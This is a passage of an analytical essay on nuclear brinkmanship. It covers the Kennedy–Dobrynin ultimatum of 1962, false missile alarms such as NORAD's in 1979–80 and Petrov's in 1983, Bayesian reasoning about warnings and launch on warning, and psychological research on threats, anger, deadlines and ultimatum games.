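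Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin each wrote an account of their meeting. Dobrynin cabled Moscow the same night (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962), and Kennedy reported to the secretary of state three days later (*Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, 1962).

| | Kennedy's memorandum | Dobrynin's cable |
|---|---|---|
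| Demand | A commitment to remove the missile bases | Stop work on the bases and make the weapons unusable, under international control |
| Deadline | "By at least tomorrow" | An answer on Sunday, if possible |
| Penalty | The United States would remove the bases itself, and there would be dead Russians as well as dead Americans | Bombing in the extreme case, then a Soviet reply in Europe and a war that would kill millions |
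| Description | "Just a statement of fact" | "A request, and not an ultimatum" |
| Turkey | No deal possible, but a line that Kennedy or someone else crossed out says that matters could be resolved after four or five months | No great difficulty if this was the only obstacle, but it would take four or five months and had to stay secret |

Robert Kennedy's demand was an ultimatum because it had a deadline and a stated penalty, even though he denied it. Dobrynin replied that his government would never accept an ultimatum, but the denial let Khrushchev agree to a request without breaking that principle. Robert Kennedy also named a day for the answer but no hour for the bombing, so a late reply would not automatically have forced the United States to choose between attacking and backing down.

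The deadline was short, but the Soviet side could meet it. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer in principle by Sunday, which needed only a decision in Moscow, and the Soviets could dismantle the missiles later.

The threatened attack was conventional, which made it more believable than a nuclear strike. Robert Kennedy presented nuclear war as something that might follow whether or not anyone wanted it. He told Dobrynin that if American planes began to return fire, "a chain reaction will quickly start that will be very hard to stop". He also mentioned generals who were "itching for a fight". This is very close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but Kennedy's fear may have been genuine, since Dobrynin thought he had never seen him so upset.

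Neither account is neutral, because Robert Kennedy had a secret to protect and Dobrynin had reason to show Moscow that he had stood firm. The best evidence for the Turkish offer is the crossed-out line, since somebody thought it worth hiding. In a later cable, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported that on 30 October Kennedy confirmed an understanding to remove the missiles from Turkey, with no mention of any link to Cuba. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, were among the officials who denied the deal for years.

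### What the way out was worth

The formula from Powell's auction shows why an offer might make a threat work better. With the earlier invented figures, a government's resolve is about 2 per cent. If an offer means the government would lose 2 instead of 10 by giving way, its resolve falls to 12 ÷ 1,010, or about 1.2 per cent. The sender can then get what it wants at a lower risk to both sides, provided it loses less by making the offer than it would have lost from the extra danger.

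Khrushchev could tell his colleagues about the secret offer to remove US missiles from Turkey, but he could not make it public, so it did little to ease his humiliation in the eyes of the world. The open promise not to invade Cuba gave him something to point to. For Kennedy, secrecy protected his standing in NATO. It also misled the public about how the crisis had ended, because the early accounts by his friends described a president who had simply made the Soviet Union back down.

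It is hard to tell how much either the threat or the offer achieved, because Khrushchev was already looking for a settlement. On 25 October, two days before Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, Khrushchev suggested to the Presidium, the Soviet leadership, that he could withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to attack Cuba, according to notes taken by the Soviet official Vladimir Malin (Cold War International History Project, 2024). He asked for more in his second letter, after reading a newspaper column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that suggested a trade.

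The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, go further and argue that when the Presidium met on Sunday 28 October, Khrushchev had decided to accept Kennedy's terms before he heard about the conversation with Dobrynin. If they are right, he did not need the concession on Turkey to accept.

Morgan gives more weight to Saturday's shocks, arguing that the loss of Anderson's plane and a message from Fidel Castro made Khrushchev more determined to close the deal. Castro had urged him to launch a full nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev later told his ambassador in Havana that the ambassador's telegram about this had played a role. The ambassador's first warning reached Moscow on Saturday afternoon and may have influenced him, but the full letter arrived at 1 p.m. on Sunday, too late to be the cause because the Presidium had already met that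 morning.

Most likely, Khrushchev had decided in principle by Friday to withdraw the missiles, and Saturday's events determined when he did so and what he got in return. He announced his acceptance over the radio to save time. "We had to act very quickly," he told a visitor soon afterwards.

It is also unclear what Kennedy would have done after a refusal. Morgan believes he would have attacked. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds that the documents do not settle the question. Rusk said in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared another way out, in which the head of the United Nations would propose a public trade of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. If so, the threat Robert Kennedy delivered may have been partly a bluff.

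### Did the leaders use the risk or just live with it?

Both leaders began by using brinkmanship. Khrushchev compared his policy to filling a glass until the water stands slightly above the rim. Kennedy chose the blockade partly because it would put pressure on Khrushchev, and US preparations to invade Cuba were easy to see.

By Saturday both leaders were mostly trying to reduce the risk of war. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about two men pulling on a rope with a "knot of war" in it, which would get tighter the harder they pulled. Kennedy had asked whether there was some way to avoid a first clash with a Soviet submarine. The admiral running the blockade consulted Washington before deciding whether to stop a Soviet ship. But Washington did not control everything. When McNamara questioned the navy about its operations, the chief of naval operations swore at him and told him to go back to his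 quarters. After that McNamara received a briefing every half hour, but he did not learn from it that sailors were wrapping charges in cardboard.

Schelling's theory can accommodate all of this, but it treats danger as a way to put pressure on the other side, which works only if the other side can see the danger. Robert Kennedy used the loss of Anderson's plane effectively. He could not use the torpedo on B-59 or the 104 short-range warheads because he did not know about them. Khrushchev knew about the warheads but never mentioned them, so they put no pressure on President Kennedy.

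This also makes it hard to judge the size of the risk. Kennedy later guessed that it was almost as high as the model by Dixit and colleagues suggests. Sherwin concludes that luck decided the outcome. Radchenko replies that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen, and he thinks that neither leader seriously considered starting a nuclear war. Both points can be true, because none of Saturday's incidents depended on a leader wanting one. When Kennedy went to bed that night, his forces were still preparing to invade Cuba on Monday or Tuesday, and nobody had told them to expect nuclear weapons on the beaches.

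## When does a false alarm become a reason to launch?

The most dangerous mistakes of October 1962 happened where American and Soviet forces were close to each other. But a warning system can make a government believe it is under attack even when the other side's forces have not moved. Such false alarms happen often, and as far as anyone knows, officers have always recognised them in time. This would be harder in a crisis, because people who already expect an attack are much more likely to believe the alarm.

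### From sensor to leader

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the United States detected missile launches at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Radars then detected the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine near the coast and several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union. Because satellites and radars detect different physical signals, a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other.

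Computers turn the signals into a missile count and send it to four command posts. The main one is NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The others are the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and a reserve post in Maryland. At any sign of a threat, duty officers at the four posts hold a conference call and bring in more senior people if they cannot rule out an attack.

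| Conference call | Who joins | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

Errors can enter at any point. Satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also detect other sources of heat. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, at four in the morning to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

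People also cause false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar station used training data to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. As Podvig recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff in Moscow. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

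### Four false alarms

| Date | Cause | Time until someone judged it false | Who did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data on NORAD's live displays | Six or eight minutes | NORAD |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment | A few minutes, though the alert lasted 33 | Officers at all the command posts |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet software that misread satellite data in difficult light | Under five minutes | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov |
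| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The alarm of November 1979 was the most convincing. Software simulating a Soviet attack for a computer test got into the live displays, and NORAD could never reproduce the fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The screens showed what a real all-out attack would look like, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, 2015). Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Satellite data exposed the error after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), or eight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

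During one of these false alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, reportedly got a call at 3 a.m. telling him that 250 missiles had been launched. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

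The June alarm came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip started replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's duty officer sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines.

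Podvig reconstructed that night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). By 2.28 NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected anything. But at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the discussion to a threat assessment conference, and two minutes later a command plane took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert at 2.58. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and SAC sent its crews to their planes again.

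Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Officers had noticed that the sensors had detected no missiles, that the numbers followed no pattern and that different posts were seeing different numbers. But in 1985, officials from the GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig accepts that starting the engines was a reversible step, but finds no good reason why the alert went on so long. He blames procedures that assumed a Soviet attack could come at any minute. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other posts until engineers added a display afterwards.

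Petrov commanded the Soviet satellite warning centre on the night of its alarm, at a tense time in relations with the United States. The computers reported one American missile, then four more, and automatically passed the alarm to the General Staff. His crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that an American attack meant to cripple the Soviet Union would have used far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he said later, as Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports.

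Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger, because several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm. If they had believed it, the leadership could have sent a "preliminary command", which let a launch order reach the missiles but was not itself a launch order. The leadership would then normally have waited to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig has found no sign that anyone at the General Staff considered acting on the alarm.

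The 1995 case is the least certain. Norway had announced that it would launch a rocket to study the upper atmosphere, but the notice probably never reached the Russian radar operators, and the rocket was much bigger than earlier ones from the same site. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal Russian leaders would use to authorise a nuclear launch. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked only after the incident.

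### A real missile and no attack

In the four cases above, a government received warning of an attack that was not happening. On 9 March 2022 Pakistan's radars correctly detected an Indian missile, but India had fired it by accident. The BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, flew for about seven minutes, according to The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'*. It came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports no casualties.

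India first blamed the accidental firing of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan on a technical malfunction during maintenance. Its air force later blamed the crew. A convoy had set out for an inspection with the missiles' combat connectors still attached, and the crew failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* points out that India had a financial reason to prefer blaming human error, because it had just agreed to sell the same missile to the Philippines for about $375 million.

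Pakistan did not fire back when India accidentally fired a missile into its territory. Its military spokesman described the missile as "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain its intentions, according to Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. Pakistani officers had seen no Indian troop movements and intercepted no unusual messages, which South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* treats as signs of an accident. India took 48 hours to confirm the mistake, according to Kimball (2022) in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. Better radars would not have helped in the meantime, because Pakistan's radars had tracked the missile correctly but could not show whether the launch was deliberate. In a crisis, both armies would have been moving and exchanging more messages than usual, so Pakistan would have lost its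 best evidence that the launch was an accident.

### What the same alarm means in a crisis

An officer who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an attack is under way. This depends on how reliable the sensors are and on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior probability. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a warning system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm in a given hour and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. In calm times, the chance of an attack in that hour might be one in a million. A million such hours would contain about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so when an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1 per cent.

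Now suppose that a crisis has raised the prior to one in a thousand. Ten thousand such hours would contain ten attacks, of which the system would detect 9.9 on average, and one false alarm. The same alarm from the same sensors now means a chance of 9.9 ÷ 10.9, or about 91 per cent. In general,

chance of attack after an alarm = (prior × 0.99) ÷ [prior × 0.99 + (1 − prior) × 0.0001]

Petrov had one more piece of evidence, the small number of missiles reported. The last column shows the result if we assume that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few, and that every false alarm would show that few.

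| Chance of attack in that hour, before the alarm | After an alarm | After an alarm that shows only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

Petrov's reasoning was therefore very good in September 1983 but would have been much weaker in the middle of a war. The NORAD officers in 1979 could not have used it at all, because their screens showed a full-scale attack.

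An ultimatum raises the prior probability of an attack as the deadline approaches. If the target thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sender will attack during the last ten hours, the prior for each hour is about one in a hundred, and an alarm raises the probability of attack to 99 per cent. The sender's officers have a similar problem, because they may expect the target to fire before it loses its weapons. Near the deadline, leaders on both sides could be almost certain of an attack on evidence they would have dismissed a month earlier.

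Leaders could also be wrong about the prior probability of an attack. A leader who thinks it is one in a thousand when it is really one in a million will conclude from an alarm that the chance of attack is 91 per cent, when it is actually 1 per cent. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, when more aircraft are flying and tired crews are working longer shifts. If they became ten times as frequent, an alarm at a prior of one in a thousand would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack, but a leader who didn't know about the change would still put it at 91 per cent.

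At the original rate, each side has about a 3 per cent chance of at least one false alarm during a thirteen-day crisis, and the chance that either side has one is about 6 per cent. This rate does not seem exaggerated, since the United States held threat assessment conferences about once every 3,300 hours in 1979 and 1980.

### Seeing what one expects

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is reasonable to interpret unclear evidence in the light of what one already believes, as scientists do. A government that treated every report as if it knew nothing else could never reach a decision. But Jervis thought that people do not notice how much their expectations shape what they see, so they take the evidence as independent support for those expectations. A radar officer who expects war may report an unclear signal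 as an attack. If his general then adds his own expectation of war to that report, he counts the same expectation twice.

Jervis also found that governments tend to see an opponent's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. An exercise, an accident and a routine flight can then look like parts of one plan.

Scholars still argue about whether this happened in November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. NATO was holding Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the use of nuclear weapons. That year they simulated a move through every alert level, and aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Just before the exercise, the United States had airlifted 19,000 soldiers to Europe. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, wrongly told its stations abroad that American forces had gone on alert, and suggested that the countdown to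 a first strike might have begun under cover of the exercise. The Soviet Union had itself hidden its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 behind an exercise, so its officers had good reason to know that this could work.

Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, drawing on about 100 interviews, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Sceptics answer that Able Archer does not appear in the known records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, and that several senior officials later denied knowing of any plan to strike first. Others reply that some records are still secret, and that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital and may have discussed the matter there.

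The evidence suggests real alarm at lower levels of the Soviet command, but it does not support the claim that Moscow was about to attack. In 2021 the United States released intelligence suggesting that a Soviet air commander had ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. American officers noticed the unusual Soviet activity but decided not to raise their own alert, a step that would have made the KGB's false report of an American alert true.

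### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons that always fire when they give the order and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with one aim make the other harder to achieve. Locks, codes and rules requiring two people to act together make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they also give a valid order more ways to fail. Keeping weapons on alert, or letting junior officers fire if they lose contact with headquarters, has the opposite effect.

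The Soviet Union usually gave more weight to preventing an unauthorised or accidental launch than to ensuring that its weapons would always fire when ordered. According to Podvig, it did not fly bombers on patrol with nuclear weapons, and its engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime, its missiles physically could not carry out a launch order until a preliminary command had gone out.

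In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent a false order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces, telling them to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. Such scepticism helps prevent a launch by mistake, but if the order had been real, it would have left nearly all of the force at its normal readiness.

The balance tends to shift toward launching in a crisis, when governments worry more about losing their weapons. In October 1962, the fighters that went to meet a lost spy plane carried nuclear missiles because of the higher alert. India's accident shows the danger on a small scale, since the crew could not have fired the missile if someone had disconnected it before the convoy moved.

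### Should a government fire on warning?

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before any weapon has landed. The main argument for it is that it deters attacks on missile silos, whose positions the other side knows. An attacker might be tempted to strike if it could destroy the missiles in half an hour, but it would have less reason to do so if the defender could launch them before the silos were hit. Missiles from submarines might also kill the leader or destroy the command posts within minutes, so a government that waits for proof may lose the ability to order a launch.

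Supporters add that having the option does not oblige anyone to use it. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the Senate's investigation of the June alarms to dispute the charge that America's 400 silo-based missiles are on a "hair trigger". Hart and Goldwater had stressed that there were many steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack, all controlled by senior officials.

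Opponents answer that a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that the United States weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s when it made launching under attack part of its war plans, because confirming that an attack was real became less important. Opponents also argue that a country with missile submarines can wait and retaliate hours or days later. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quotes President Ronald Reagan complaining that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

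How sure a leader should be before firing depends on what he loses by waiting. Suppose that firing on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, which is a loss of 1,000, as in earlier examples. If the attack is real, the war happens either way, but waiting adds a further loss, *x*, because some of his missiles are destroyed on the ground. Firing is then better on average only if the chance that the attack is real is above

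1,000 ÷ (1,000 + *x*)

If most of his weapons are on submarines, *x* might be 50, and he needs to be more than 95 per cent sure, so the 91 per cent alarm is not enough. If nearly all of them are in silos, *x* might be 500, and he should fire at anything above 67 per cent. In the last hours of the ultimatum described earlier, when an alarm means a 99 per cent chance of attack, the calculation implies that even the leader with submarines should fire. That is a good reason to distrust the calculation, because the 99 per cent comes almost entirely from his own estimate that an attack was likely.

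Launch on warning is most useful before an attack, when it may discourage the other side from trying. Once missiles seem to be on their way, firing does little to protect the country's own cities. A government might therefore want others to believe that it would fire on warning while privately intending to wait. But for the bluff to be believable, missiles and crews have to be ready to fire within minutes, and a false alarm could then reach a leader who is less sure about waiting than he was in peacetime.

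Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and chose instead to absorb an attack before retaliating. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has more explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, since the Soviet reasons for waiting still apply.

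## What do threat, anger and a deadline do to a leader's judgement?

In June 1980 a faulty chip made an American display show 200 incoming missiles, and officers decided not to believe the warning. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, have built a theory of brinkmanship around such decisions. Schelling thought the uncertainty in a nuclear threat came from outside the leader's control. Pauly and McDermott argue that the leader's own choice is uncertain too. Even a leader with complete control of his weapons may not know what he will do when he is frightened, humiliated or under attack, and his opponent knows even less. An opponent who is afraid enough of an irrational choice may give way, so a threat can work even when the leader has kept every decision in his own hands.

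### Where the leader still has a choice

Pauly and McDermott describe three mechanisms, which can overlap in a real crisis.

| Mechanism | Where the chance comes from | What the leader still decides | Biases that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A malfunction, a collision or a badly aimed warning shot | Whether to respond, and how | Overestimating his own control and the other side's unity |
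| Self-control | Panic, rage or a misread warning | Whether to escalate, though emotion or bad information distorts the decision | Desire for revenge, overconfidence, misperception |
| Control of others | A subordinate, an ally or the enemy acts | How much authority to hand out, and how close to go to the enemy's limits | Underestimating how others will react |

An accident, even the mistaken detonation of a weapon, becomes a nuclear war only if somebody then decides to launch. Pauly and McDermott therefore replace Schelling's slope with a cliff that has ledges, where a climber who slips may land hurt but still able to decide whether to climb back up.

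Two biases make leaders careless about accidents. People at the top of a hierarchy tend to overestimate how much they control events. Jervis found that they also exaggerate how united the other side is, while expecting it to notice their own divisions. During the Cold War, many American officials treated the Soviet Union as a monolith, yet assumed Moscow knew that Congress could overturn what they said. A leader who thinks this way will assume that the other side's accident was ordered, and expect the other side to recognise that his own was not.

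A leader may lose self-control because he panics, wants revenge or feels that his honour is at stake. Diplomats sometimes use this possibility as a warning. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, said that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the conflict. Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, answered that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops."

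The third mechanism is that the decision passes to someone else. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Charles Portal, told Sir Arthur Harris of Bomber Command to concentrate on oil and transport targets in Germany. Harris kept bombing cities, and only 6 per cent of his bombs the next month went to oil targets. A commander with authority to fire a nuclear weapon could also ignore his instructions, and he is as prone to rage and panic as the leader who gave them. In a limited war the enemy may decide. President Kennedy acknowledged this during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when he wrote to NATO's supreme commander that the Allies "only partially control the timing and scale of nuclear weapons use".

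### Does unpredictability help the sender?

Pauly and McDermott criticise Schelling for leaving out human psychology. He wrote that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly and is useful only because others will act to avoid it. They argue that many people enjoy hurting someone who has hurt them, so a leader may retaliate even when it gains him nothing. However, their disagreement with Schelling is partly one of emphasis. He had listed panic and madness among the ways a war could start, and he wrote of an enemy that "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves".

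Pauly and McDermott disagree more sharply with Powell, who argued in 1985 that a threat can leave something to chance only if leaders can lose control of escalation, because otherwise it would depend on an implausible irrational act. They think such acts are plausible. They also object that Powell's autonomous risk grows simply because a crisis continues, whereas in their view leaders choose to create risks. That objection is less fair to his later models, in which governments choose whether to escalate and how much force to use. Those models still use a probability in place of the decision that turns an incident into a war. Pauly and McDermott explain why that probability is above zero, but not how large it is.

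In the roundtable *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), Marika Landau-Wells points out that a threat's effect depends on what the target believes. The target should be less frightened by the danger of accidents if it realises that a leader can still hold back after one, but more frightened if it thinks the leader may put revenge before survival.

Joshua Rovner doubts that psychology gives the sender of a threat much leverage. He argues that a target that overestimates its opponent's competence will not believe that events are slipping out of the opponent's control, and that a leader who relies on accidents or apparent recklessness reveals that he would rather not make a clear threat. Rovner also asks why, if leaders are so emotional, there has been no nuclear war in eight decades, and answers that another emotion, the special fear of nuclear weapons,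 has restrained them. President Eisenhower worried in private about carrying out his nuclear threats in the first Taiwan Strait crisis of the 1950s, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do.

Janice Gross Stein thinks that leaders may discover their own limits only when someone crosses them. She expects a sudden Russian collapse in Ukraine to be more dangerous than a slow war of attrition, because leaders would have little time to get used to their losses. They might then panic and either negotiate or use a nuclear weapon, and she wants the theory to specify when each would happen.

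Pauly and McDermott accept Rovner's point in principle but think the net effect is still unclear. This is a considerable concession, because a theory in which emotion can make a target either yield or resist fits almost any outcome unless the theory can predict which emotion will dominate.

### Anger, fear and revenge

Anger and fear have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and colleagues (2003) made some members of a representative sample of 973 Americans feel angry and others afraid. The frightened participants gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions, while the angry ones gave lower estimates and planned fewer. The sender of an ultimatum wants the target to be afraid, but a public demand with a deadline may well anger the target's leader, who would then underestimate the danger that was meant to make him comply.

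The desire for revenge is useful for deterrence. A leader whose cities have been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so a strictly rational attacker might expect no retaliation. McDermott and two colleagues argued in 2017 that deterrence is stable largely because everyone understands that people retaliate anyway. In compellence, where a threat is meant to force the other side to act, the same impulse works against whoever makes the threat. Landau-Wells cites seven experiments in which people chose to escalate when they felt that another player had wronged them and they were able to respond on reflex.

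Pressure can also come from the public and the legislature. After an explosion sank the American warship *Maine* in Havana harbour in 1898, an angry Congress pushed for war with Spain. President William McKinley later said that a peaceful solution might have been possible if public opinion had been different.

Emotion can help judgement as well as damage it. Pauly and McDermott cite studies of patients with brain injuries which suggest that people need emotions to make sensible decisions. Fear may have helped Kennedy and Khrushchev to stop escalating.

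### Gambling to avoid a loss

People often take bigger risks to escape a loss than to make a gain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this in *Prospect Theory* (1979) with hypothetical choices about money. Offered a certain gain of 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000, 80 per cent of their respondents took the certain gain. Offered a certain loss of 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 92 per cent took the gamble, although its average loss was higher, at 3,200.

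This finding matters in a crisis because both sides may see giving way as a loss. The target has to surrender something it already has, and the sender has to abandon a public demand. That is not enough to conclude that both will gamble.

But Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. This time 83 per cent took the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance. This is much closer to the choice facing the target of a nuclear threat, which can accept a modest loss now or run a small risk of an enormous one. Prospect theory therefore predicts that most targets would be cautious at the start of a crisis. It predicts that a leader will gamble when he expects to lose something huge even if he backs down, such as his army or his hold on power, and escalation offers some hope of avoiding that loss. A leader who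 believes he has events under control may also treat a small risk as no risk, and then his fear of unlikely disasters no longer restrains him.

### Refusing a bad offer

The laboratory ultimatum game tests how people respond to a demand they find unfair. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. This game resembles the three-step game, except that the punishment for refusing is automatic, so the responder can't doubt the threat. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

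Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 42 economics students in Cologne play the ultimatum game in pairs, with between 4 and 10 German marks to split. Proposers offered a little over a third of the money on average. Some responders refused offers that would have paid them something, and more did so when the students played again a week later. In the many later versions of the game, responders reject offers below a fifth of the sum about half the time.

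Who makes the offer also matters. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had 19 people respond to offers from human partners and from a computer. The participants were more likely to reject an unfair offer if they thought it came from a person, which suggests they were punishing the proposer as well as judging the sum.

People may refuse a low offer more readily when they have only a few marks to lose. Andersen and colleagues (2011) tested this in villages in north-east India, with sums that ranged from less than a day's wages to most of a year's. Responders refused the same percentage share less often as the sum grew, and almost never refused at the highest stakes. A government facing nuclear destruction has far more to lose than these villagers did, so resentment alone is unlikely to make it refuse an ultimatum. Resentment could still lead it to refuse if it already doubts the threat.

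A threat may provoke resistance even when the terms are fair. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is being restricted want to win it back, a reaction he called reactance. Health researchers use the idea to study why messages can backfire, as in *Persuasive Messages Social Norms and Reactance* (2022), about a campaign for mask-wearing on a university campus. Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman applied it to international politics in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2022). Their survey experiments separated the effect of being threatened from the effects of the threat's severity and credibility, and found that the threat itself made people more willing to resist. If they are right, raising the penalty may also strengthen resistance by making the target feel more pushed around. Robert Kennedy insisted in 1962 that he was making a request, which may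 have helped for this reason.

### What a deadline does

Refusals also depend on how quickly people have to answer. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Grimm and Mengel made some responders in the ultimatum game wait about ten minutes before deciding. Responders accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers when they decided at once, compared with 60 to 80 per cent after the delay. The effect was large, although the sums were small and nobody was in danger. A very short deadline may bring a refusal that the target would have reconsidered the next day.

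Pressure also narrows what people think about. When a choice involves too many considerations, people tend to decide by their most important aim instead of weighing them all, which is known as the prominence effect. For leaders that aim is usually security, so small gains in safety can outweigh enormous harm to other people. *Vladimir Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Slovic and McDermott, 2023) applies the prominence effect to the Russian president.

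McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists several biases, including overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting plans to go faster and better than they do) and the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement too much because the evidence seems to fit together). She is most worried about authoritarian leaders whose institutions do little to restrain them.

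### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a nuclear expert at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), used virtual reality to study decisions under this kind of pressure. Participants played an American president who has just learned of an incoming attack. Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project.

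In ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*, a Guardian reporter describes trying a simulation of a missile attack on the United States. Sensors had detected 299 missiles from Russia, probably heading for American missile silos. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the officer holding the launch plans said nothing, as he was trained to. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president had 15 minutes to respond and a choice of strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

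Kütt told the Guardian that most participants picked an option that escalated the conflict and very few decided not to respond, according to Virtual Uncle's *You have full control of the United States’ arsenal of nuclear weaponry*. Weiner said people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in such a situation.

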